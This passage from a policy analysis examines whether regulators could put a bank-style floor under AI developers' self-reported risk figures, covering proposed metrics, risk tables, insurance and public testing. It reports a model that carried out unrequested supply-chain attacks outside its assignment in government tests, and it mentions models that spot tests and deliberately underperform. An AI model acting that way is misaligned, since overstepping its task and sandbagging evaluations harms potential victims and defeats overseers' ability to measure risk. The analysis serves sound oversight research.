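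Many developers also report marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Reporting risk this way can hide a steady increase in the total. If each new model is 10% riskier than the best one already available, the risk will have more than doubled after eight releases, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

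The most detailed grading of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), doesn't require numbers either. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is that the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, but a statement without numbers can satisfy it. The scores were still low, and six companies that had promised a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

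### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main rules for advanced AI that the EU and the US adopted or proposed in 2025. It focuses mainly on models that companies use only internally, but the comparison also shows what a regulator receives.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety framework, a detailed report on each model it puts on the market, and reports of serious incidents | The developer decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment |
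| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | No underlying test data and no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration as a developer | No underlying test data and no independent verification |
| Federal bill (AIREA), proposed | Code, data and the model itself, on request | No enforcement for models used only inside the company |

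None of these rules requires developers to give a numeric probability of harm. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate in words or broad categories, such as "very low".

A regulator would therefore have to establish a risk figure for companies to report before it could check one. It would need to define the harm (say, a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage), the period, and whether the figure covers one model or everything the company runs. It would also have to choose between what risk managers call inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk, which remains after them. If one company reported inherent risk and another reported residual risk, the first could look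 far more dangerous because of that difference alone.

### A formula modeled on risk-weighted assets

The first candidate for the regulator's side of the comparison is a standard figure, which a fixed formula or table would produce for every developer. The most detailed published attempt is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. It proposes three metrics for AI systems that developers use in their own research and operations. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), measures how much damage a system could do:

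ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A is the model's autonomy, on a scale where the most autonomous system in the industry scores 1. R is the model's reach, or how much it can affect. The paper's worked example is an invented research assistant with about 400 users inside one company.

| Factor | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
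|---|---|---|
| Compute (C) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy (A) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach (R) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ECAR | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The regulator would use the cautious estimate. In the example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, and the assistant falls into it only because the developer disclosed too little about its tools for a precise estimate. This gives developers a reason to disclose more. The Fed gives banks a similar reason by making unfavorable assumptions about missing loan data.

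The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours testers have spent trying to make the system misbehave. It multiplies each team's hours by one weight for the team's independence and another for its access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
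| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the assistant needs 412 more. The developer could supply them with about 1,370 hours from its own staff, or roughly nine people working for a month. The metric counts hours whether or not the testers find anything. An hour from the public institute counts as 0.4, barely more than the 0.3 for an hour from the developer's own team, because the institute can only query the model from outside. With full access, its hours would count in full.

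The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), measures how consistently the system behaves safely on a fixed set of tests. The assistant scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable during long tasks. Because all three results are unfavorable, the developer would have to restrict the assistant's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an audit, refrain from adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

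The paper also borrows the output floor directly. Since a developer could choose favorable values for autonomy and reach, the regulator would publish tables precise enough for any trained evaluator to assign the same values. The developer would disclose both its own ECAR and the standard one, so outsiders could ask why they differ. For example, if the developer put autonomy at 0.5 and reach at 0.1, its figure would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than half the best estimate in the table above.

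So far, only argument supports these metrics. The paper contains no experiments, its thresholds are illustrative, and it leaves the standard tables to a future trial with a single developer. One objection is that the metrics build estimates on other estimates and could give false assurance. The author responds by treating them as measurements to test and correct in practice exercises.

A harder problem is that ECAR is measured in weighted computing operations, so a model with twice the ECAR of another may not be twice as likely to cause harm. Multiplying by reach also makes ECAR very sensitive to assumptions about containment. If the developer persuaded the regulator that the assistant's reach was only 0.01, its ECAR would fall to 2.1 × 10²⁴, even though containment failure is one of the main dangers of a capable internal system.

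### Reserves as a share of revenue

A former investment-bank trader has suggested a more literal version of bank capital, in which AI developers would hold financial reserves equal to a percentage of their revenue from tokens, the units of text they charge customers for. The percentage would depend on how capable the model is and how well others can verify its behavior.

| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
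|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with firm limits | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General, with outside audits | Passes standard tests and outside attempts to break it; proofs cover some outputs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and opaque | Nobody can verify its reasoning; few or no proofs | 20–35% or more |

A company with $10 billion of token revenue would need at least $2 billion for an opaque model, but at most $1 billion if it moved the model into the middle category. The proposer argues that investors would price in this cost, which would give the company a reason to make its model safer before any harm occurred. Fines and lawsuits apply only after harm has occurred, and companies have little incentive to set money aside for them.

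The percentages are illustrative, and no data on losses support them. Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. A developer that used its most capable model only for its own research would earn no token revenue from it and would need no reserve for it. Yet Kwon and Casper say internal models often have fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones. The requirement would be heaviest for widely sold products, where customers and outside researchers can at least notice problems.

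It is also unclear what the reserve would absorb. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains why capital works for banks with a standard property of financial risk measures:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Here ρ is the measured risk of a financial position X, and m is an amount of money added to it. An extra $1 million of capital reduces the measured risk by exactly $1 million because capital and losses are both measured in money, and money can make up for lost money. A reserve could compensate the victims of a fraud, but it could not undo mass deaths or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. The trader accepts that these harms matter more than financial ones, but defends the reserve as one of the few tools policymakers can use. It may well change a developer's incentives, but it adds little as a check on the developer's risk estimate until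 someone can explain why an opaque model should be assigned 20% rather than 2%.

### A common scale for likelihood and severity

Neither proposal produces a probability of harm. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a method that does, at least roughly. They adapted it from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. For a simple case of misuse:

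P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor considers a cyberattack that causes more than $7 billion of damage within a year, and puts the three probabilities at 50%, 5% and 10%. Multiplying them gives 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

The method doesn't ask for more precision than this. It sorts likelihoods into levels that each cover a factor of ten, and severities into six levels, from at least one death or $10 million of damage to more than 500 million deaths. A fixed table then converts each pair into a risk level between 0 and 9. Part of it looks like this:

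| Chance within the period | $7 billion+ or 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The cyberattack gets a 5. If the assessor halved the probability of misuse, the result would be 1 in 800, which is still a 5. Under the Basel formula, by contrast, almost any cut to a bank's estimated probability of default reduces the capital it must hold. But a developer whose estimate is just above a boundary between levels could still move down a level with a tiny change.

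The table also lets a regulator compare very different harms. A 1-in-100 chance of 700 deaths and a 1-in-100-million chance of 500 million deaths both get a 6, and their expected deaths are similar, at 7 and 5. The scale still needs work, since it has no level for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

This table resembles Basel's IRB formula more than its standardized risk weights. The conversion is fixed, but the inputs are the assessor's own estimates, so a developer that assessed itself could still report low ones. Wisakanto and colleagues try to limit underestimates. Team members first estimate separately, then discuss large differences and keep the highest estimate that remains. They also use the highest risk level among several scenarios instead of the average. These rules help if one team member is more cautious than the rest, but not if the whole team works for a company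 that wants a low number. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that badly aligned incentives could seriously degrade the results.

The method could therefore supply the form of a reported risk figure: a named scenario, a period, a severity and a range of probabilities, with the reasoning for each step. To produce a standard figure, the regulator would have to set the assumptions for some steps itself. For example, it might require every developer to assume at least a 5% chance of misuse for any model that passes a certain hacking test and has more than a million users. There would be little evidence for choosing 5% over 1%. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may reach different results and that nobody can properly validate estimates for unprecedented events. Their workbook was still an early version in its first user trials.

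### A test that a public body runs itself

The second candidate follows the Fed's stress test. A public body would put every developer's model through the same scenario and measure the results itself, without relying on the developer's estimate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already runs similar tests for cyberattacks. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release if a model does badly.

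In September 2026, AISI published results from testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other organizations rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

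The comparison is useful because the same body measured the same behavior both times. The newer model did this between four and five times as often, a difference that would not be visible in a verbal rating. But if a model's true rate were 29%, a test of 50 runs could easily give anything from 17% to 41% by chance, so a regulator that attached consequences to the result would need many runs.

A regulator would need to know much more than a test success rate to estimate the probability of harm, as the next table shows. Only the first value there comes from AISI, and the others are invented.

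| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of test runs with an attack | 29.2% |
| Share of real tasks that offer such an opportunity | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of attacks that the classifiers miss | 5% |
| Share of the remaining attacks that cause serious damage | 1 in 100 |
| Tasks in a year | 100 million |
| Expected serious incidents in a year | about 1.5 |

If the classifiers missed only 0.1% of attacks, the expected number would fall to about 0.03 a year. The test can't establish which value is right, because AISI ran it without the classifiers. A model might also behave differently in real work than in a simulation, especially if it can detect that it is being tested. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, and the assessor likewise treats this result as partial evidence for one step of a longer chain.

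The Fed faces less of this problem because its models produce losses in dollars. A public AI test currently measures only the model's behavior, but it could still check part of a developer's figure. If a developer assumed that its model would attempt such an attack in 1% of these situations and the rate in the public test was 29%, the regulator could require the higher number for that step and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

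### What the regulator would need to see

Banks file detailed loan data with the Fed, but there are no comparable accounts for AI capability. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that capability is not a quantity on a balance sheet, so auditors have no totals to reconcile. A regulator calculating a standard risk figure would have to collect several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

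| Input | How the regulator could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test scores | Repeat the tests | Abilities that the tests did not bring out |
| Autonomy | Review how long the system works without approval, and what it remembers | Differences of judgment between evaluators |
| Access to tools | Inspect the system's permissions | Changes after the inspection |
| Number of users | Check account records | Effects on people who never use the system |
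| Safeguards | Try to defeat them | Internal versions that run without them |

User numbers can understate how many people an AI system affects. The invented research assistant had only about 400 users, but it could write to a software pipeline that fed the company's products, so its mistakes could affect far more people.

Some of these inputs would be easy to obtain, because a company knows how many accounts it has and how much computing power it used for training. Learning which systems exist would be harder. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators have no independent way to find out what models a company uses internally, what those models can do, or how employees use them. Companies can also change these models continuously, without the version numbers and release dates that customers expect, so a quarterly summary could be out of date by the time the regulator reads it.

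A public test needs less paperwork but deeper access to the model. Evaluators must be able to run it many times, with and without its safeguards, and confirm that it is the version the company uses. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The proposed US bill would let regulators request the model itself, though they would first need to know which company to ask.

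*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a government with more access could use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies it dislikes. The paper therefore proposes that developers file only evidence about capabilities and security, not the models themselves or users' data. This protects developers, but it prevents a regulator from rerunning a test to check a reported score. Evaluators working at the developer's offices could rerun tests without taking the model away.

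In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. These evaluators could see a system's actual permissions, check whether employees use a version without safeguards, and notice a new internal model before any public release. In the red-team metric, their hours could get full weight for access, but the weight for independence should depend on who chooses and pays them.

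The closest precedent that Kwon and Casper mention is the nuclear industry, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. Those inspectors represent a public authority with legal powers, whereas the AI evaluators would come from third parties under voluntary pledges. Unless a law or contract prevented it, a company could restrict the evaluators' access just when they began to find problems. A regulator that wanted to use their findings in a standard figure would need the right to receive the findings and underlying data directly rather than through the developer.

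## Would a floor on AI developers' reported risk figures work?

A floor could limit what a developer gains from a low risk estimate if the estimate determines an amount, such as an insurance premium. It would do much less if a regulator used the estimate only to allow or block a release. Either way, the regulator would need a standard figure that is roughly right, which may be possible for cyberattacks but is not yet possible for biological weapons.

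### Adapting the formula

The banks' rule can be rewritten for AI as:

floored figure = max(p, f × s)

Here p is the reported risk figure, s is the standard figure and f is the floor percentage. The examples below are hypothetical, and the conclusions are reasoned from the formula, not taken from a published study.

Suppose the standard figure for a certain kind of cyberattack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a developer reports 1 in 100,000. A floor set at 72.5% of the standard figure, as in Basel, would raise the developer's figure to about 1 in 1,400, or 72.5 times what it reported. In the Basel Committee's example, the floor raised the bank's risk-weighted assets by only about a third.

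One reason banks' figures differ less is that the IRB formula turns large differences in the probability of default into smaller differences in capital. For the safest-looking German company loans, correcting a nearly tenfold understatement of defaults only about tripled the capital needed. An AI risk figure is a raw probability, and two careful assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. A floor at 72.5% would override almost every estimate below the standard figure, so the developer's own analysis would have little effect on the final figure.

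A floor for such estimates needs a percentage chosen in factors of ten.

| f | Floor if s is 1 in 1,000 | Effect on a report of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.725 | About 1 in 1,400 | Rises 72.5-fold |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | Rises tenfold |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | None |

The right value of f depends on how much the standard figure might overstate the risk. If it could be up to ten times too high, an f of 0.1 ensures that the floor never exceeds the true risk. If it could be a hundred times too high, the same protection requires an f of 0.01, and the floor then has no effect on this developer. A regulator that knows little about a risk must therefore choose between a weak floor and one that may penalize safe systems.

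### A floor under a pass/fail limit

Suppose the regulator allows a release only if the floored figure is no higher than a limit, T. The larger of two numbers is below a limit only if both are, so the system passes only if:

p ≤ T and f × s ≤ T

The second condition does not contain p, so the floor acts as a separate test of the standard figure, which must be no higher than T / f. If the limit T is 1 in 10,000 and f is 0.1, the standard figure can be at most 1 in 1,000.

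| System | Reported figure | Standard figure | Floor | Result without the floor | Result with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Fail | Fail |

System A fails whatever its developer reports. The developer of system C could still pass by reporting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 5,000. So the floor blocks some systems but leaves the developers of all the others with the same incentive to understate risk.

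The result is more extreme if the regulator assigns one standard figure to a whole class of systems, such as all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The floor then bars every system in the class, including the safest, if f × s is above the limit, and changes no decision if it is below.

Under a pass/fail limit, the regulator might as well drop the floor's percentage and publish the highest standard figure it will accept. If it calculates the standard figure from tests of what a model can do, that rule is a capability threshold, which developers already use in their safety frameworks.

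### When the figure sets an amount

A floor is more useful if a higher figure costs the developer more. Suppose the attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and each developer must pay an annual charge of $10 billion multiplied by its risk figure after the floor is applied. The developer privately believes the risk is 1 in 2,000, and the standard figure is again 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | Charge if it reports 1 in 2,000 | Charge if it reports 1 in 100,000 |
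|---|---|---|
| No floor | $5 million | $0.1 million |
| f = 0.1 | $5 million | $1 million |
| f = 0.725 | $7.25 million | $7.25 million |

With an f of 0.1, understating the risk still saves the developer $4 million, compared with $4.9 million without a floor. With an f of 0.725, understating saves nothing, but the developer pays $2.25 million more than its honest estimate implies. That excess is a penalty for being safer than the standard figure if the developer's estimate is right, and the charge is still too low if the standard figure is right.

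Required safeguards could rise in steps in the same way. The regulator might require stronger security once the floored figure reaches 1 in 10,000, and permanent outside monitoring at 1 in 1,000. Each step is a pass/fail test, so a developer whose estimate is near a boundary has a strong reason to understate it. But with several steps, a single wrong figure lowers protection by one level instead of determining whether the system may operate at all.

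Insurance would add a risk estimate from a company that loses money if the estimate is too low. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer, which its customers own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. A developer that owned its insurer could set its own premium, much as a bank with an internal model influences its own capital requirement.

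Insurers can also underprice risk to win market share, as critics cited by Trout have documented. A floor on premiums could limit this if the regulator had a standard figure to base it on.

### The debate over numeric thresholds

All these rules are based on the idea that a number should influence what a developer may do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined that idea in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), before most developers had published a safety framework. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage. Other industries have such limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

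Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. But they warn that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, and suggest that regulators could make their own. Because nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, they recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions about particular systems. The pass/fail calculation above supports a similar conclusion.

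*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found similar caution among 166 experts in late 2024. The experts rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| A system above a risk threshold needs further scrutiny before release | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
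| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly numeric | 0.62 |

The experts' average response was exactly zero on whether a system above the threshold should automatically be barred. They evidently saw a number as a reason to examine a system more closely, which is a more modest use of a number than in a capital requirement. The survey may overstate support for thresholds because it did not directly ask whether they are a good idea.

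Several later papers argue for numeric risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a numeric one, so developers learn less from it. Numbers also reveal disagreements that words can hide, as when two assessors both call a risk "low" but one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that a regulator cannot consistently enforce a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon.

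Other researchers doubt that the figures would be informative. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors capability thresholds for now because they avoid the compounding uncertainty of likelihood estimates. For example, a risk estimate might multiply three probabilities, each of which could be three times too high or too low. The result would be wrong by a factor of 27 if all the errors went the same way, and typically by a factor of about seven if they were independent.

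*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) tries to make this uncertainty easier to inspect with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes in which the probability of each cause depends on the ones before it. A regulator could change one assumption and see how the final figure changes. That would help it find the assumption behind a low estimate, but the evidence would still be missing.

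*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that AI could cause harms nobody has yet imagined, so nobody can assign them a probability. This is a strong argument against a single figure for a system's total risk, but a weaker one against a figure for one named harm, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage. A regulator that relied on a list of named harms would still need some other protection against harms that aren't on it.

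A precise limit can also hide a choice about values. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarizes a discussion among experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit, notes that setting any threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough. A floor's percentage partly hides that decision, because moving f from 0.1 to 0.05 looks like a technical change even though it doubles the standard risk that the public must accept under the pass/fail rule.

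### How well does the comparison with banks hold?

The Basel floor is based on decades of data on loan losses, while the worst AI harms have not happened. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that statisticians disagree about what an absence of events implies. Some would estimate the probability as zero, and others would start from a prior estimate and lower it as safe years go by. Evidence of safety accumulates slowly. If 20 similar systems each ran for a year without causing the harm, the true annual probability could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim that the probability is no more than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 system-years without the harm.

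The best reply is that backtesting also fails for banks' safest loans, and a floor is useful there because the supervisor does not have to prove any estimate wrong. This is only a partial answer, because the regulator still needs data to set the standard figure. Some data exist for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so the choice of starting point alone could change a standard figure by a factor of thirty.

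Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, and the harm attributed to the model is $125 million. Economists who study bank risk would recognize the method, but most of its inputs for AI are still the researchers' assumptions. For biological attacks, the researchers conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number.

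A second difference is that banks measure every loss in money. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk generally as the expected harm from a system's behavior over a stated period, but someone still has to choose the unit of harm and define the event. If a system causes a given harm once in 10 billion interactions and people use it a billion times a year, the chance of at least one such harm within the year is about 10%. A developer reporting the risk per interaction and a regulator calculating it per year could not compare their figures directly.

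Regulators can solve much of this with definitions. Laws in California and New York already define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also favored separate thresholds for separate kinds of harm, which would avoid converting deaths into dollars. Definitions help less with AI systems that speed up AI research, a danger that could worsen many others. Anterola and colleagues could not trace this danger to particular harms, so they propose measuring whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond the previous trend. The floor formula does not apply to that measure, because it is a rate of progress rather than a probability of harm.

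Capital can also pay for a bank's losses, but no reserve can reverse a mass killing. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds that central banks can lend to a failing banking system, whereas no comparable rescue exists once a dangerous AI system has spread. A defender of the floor can answer that the figure could determine how well the developer secures the model, how many people may use it, or how closely outsiders monitor it, rather than an amount of money. These measures reduce the chance of harm instead of paying for it afterwards. But nobody has a formula for how much security a risk of 1 in 10,000 calls for, whereas a bank's capital follows directly from its projected losses.

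A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so the bank needs accurate estimates for its own use, even if it reports lower ones. An AI developer may have less reason to find out the true risk, because the victims of a disaster could be people who never dealt with the developer. This difference strengthens the case for outside checks. Trout argues that markets discipline companies fairly well for accidents that hurt their customers, but poorly for catastrophes that hurt others. The developer's own figure may also contain less information than a bank's, so there is less to lose by overriding it.

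AI systems change much faster than loan portfolios. In the UK government's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. A standard figure based on the earlier model would have been out of date as soon as the later one was ready. The regulator could reduce this problem by recalculating the standard figure from fresh tests of each model and letting every figure expire after a few months. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also proposes an index of how quickly capabilities are advancing across the industry. When the index rose, the regulator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten its requirements. That would work only if its staff could keep up with capabilities that, according to the paper, will change over weeks to quarters rather than the years of a credit cycle.

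Finally, bank supervisors can compare dozens of banks that lend to the same companies. Only 16 developers signed the safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Anterola and colleagues treat three as the main ones. A median of three estimates is easy to move, and any formula for so few companies will obviously affect each one, which invites lobbying. But a regulator overseeing three companies can examine each in depth. A review like the ECB's of banks' internal models would be affordable at a few AI developers, and it might make a crude formula less necessary.

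These differences do not rule out a floor for cyberattacks, where there are past losses, repeatable tests and a common unit, but they are much harder to overcome for biological weapons or loss of control.

### How developers would respond

A developer whose figure is already at the floor can't lower its charge by reducing the risk further. In the example with the $10 billion attack and an f of 0.1, the lowest possible charge is $1 million. If new monitoring cut the true risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, expected damage would fall by $400,000 a year, but the charge would stay the same. Similarly, a bank at the output floor saves no capital by choosing a safer borrower within the same standardized class.

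The regulator could adjust the standard figure to give credit for the monitoring. It would have to verify that the monitoring works, because a credit based on the developer's own claims would bring back the original problem. The EU did something like this when it let banks' own default estimates lower the standardized weight for unrated companies.

The floor might also give the regulator more honest estimates for the safest systems. The same developer can truthfully report 1 in 20,000 and pay no more than if it had reported 1 in a million, because both figures are below the floor. The floor would not have this effect if the developer feared that journalists or courts would use the higher figure against it.

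Developers could also lower the standard figure without making their systems safer. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how companies respond to risk-based rules by reducing their formal exposure, for instance by moving functions to another organization or country, or by shifting risks to their users. If the standard figure rose with the number of users, a developer might offer the model through several smaller companies. If it depended on a hacking test, the developer might train the model to refuse questions that resemble the test without removing the underlying ability. Banks can similarly tune their lending to a published stress test, although they can't train a loan to behave differently when it is being tested, as a developer can with a model.

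*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls gaming of its metrics the most structurally important way its system could fail. It proposes giving outside auditors the right to check how a developer assigned its scores, penalizing serious misreporting, and basing requirements on results over a period instead of a single day. Audits should catch false user numbers but are less likely to catch a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, a behavior the paper says researchers have already observed.

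A floor on a total creates another loophole. Suppose the regulator adds up the expected yearly damage from three harms, in millions of dollars, and sets f at 0.1.

| Harm | Standard figure | Reported figure | With a separate floor for each harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Fraud | 60 | 1 | 6 |
| Biological attacks | 40 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 26.01 | 35 |

The reported figure for biological attacks is only one four-thousandth of the standard figure, but the floor on the total, which is 20, does not bind because the relatively high figure for cyberattacks keeps the total from falling below it. For banks, a floor on the total lets errors in the standardized weights cancel out, and any capital can absorb any loss. But safeguards against hacking do nothing to prevent a biological attack, so an AI regulator would have good reason to apply the floor to each harm separately.

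### Alternatives from bank regulation

A regulator could set minimum values for individual inputs instead of limiting the final figure, as Basel does for PD and LGD. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* sets a small minimum for the reach of any highly capable model, so that a powerful model in a sealed environment does not get a near-zero ECAR, the paper's measure of potential damage. With a minimum of 0.1, a developer that claimed a reach of 0.01 would get an ECAR ten times higher than its claim implies.

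Minimum values for inputs target the assumption most likely to be wrong, but they constrain the result less when many of them are multiplied together. If each of three steps toward a cyberattack must have a probability of at least 1%, a developer can still report a risk of 1 in a million. It can also divide the attack into more steps, and adding a fourth with a probability of 10% cuts the reported risk tenfold without breaking any minimum. The regulator would therefore have to prescribe the steps as well.

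A cruder option is a backstop that, like the leverage ratio, does not use risk estimates. For example, every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations might have to admit outside evaluators and meet a fixed security standard, even if it believes the model is safe. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Computing power is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to how developers use a model, and more efficient training can produce the same abilities with less of it.

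The experts in the 2024 survey strongly agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They were split on using it to select systems for closer examination, with an average of 0.79 among respondents outside the private sector and −0.17 among those in it. Using it to select systems is more defensible, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary examination rather than a wrong decision about release.

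The regulator could also raise a figure when the evidence for it is weak. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes using the upper end of the confidence interval, which deliberately overestimates the risk. If a model shows no dangerous behavior in 100 test runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, so the developer would have to use 3%. After 1,000 clean runs, it could use 0.3%. Unlike a floor, this method gives the developer a continuing reason to gather better evidence and doesn't require the regulator to have a standard figure.

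The adjustment accounts only for chance in the test results. If the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, 1,000 clean runs lower the risk figure and give false confidence. The regulator would need a separate allowance for tests that measure the wrong thing, and there is little data for setting one.

The most demanding alternative is for the regulator to replace the developer's figure with its own, as the Fed does in its stress test. The regulator would need enough access and expertise to assess every important model itself. Like the Fed, it would also discard the developer's estimate even when that estimate was higher than its own, and so lose any warning it contained.

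A regulator able to produce such estimates could use the higher of its own figure and the developer's, which is a floor with f set at 1. The developer's warning would then still count when its figure was the higher one. If the regulator's figure were 1 in 1,000 and the developer reported 1 in 200, the requirement would be based on 1 in 200. However, reporting the higher figure would raise the developer's costs, so the rule would need to be combined with penalties for concealing what the developer knew.
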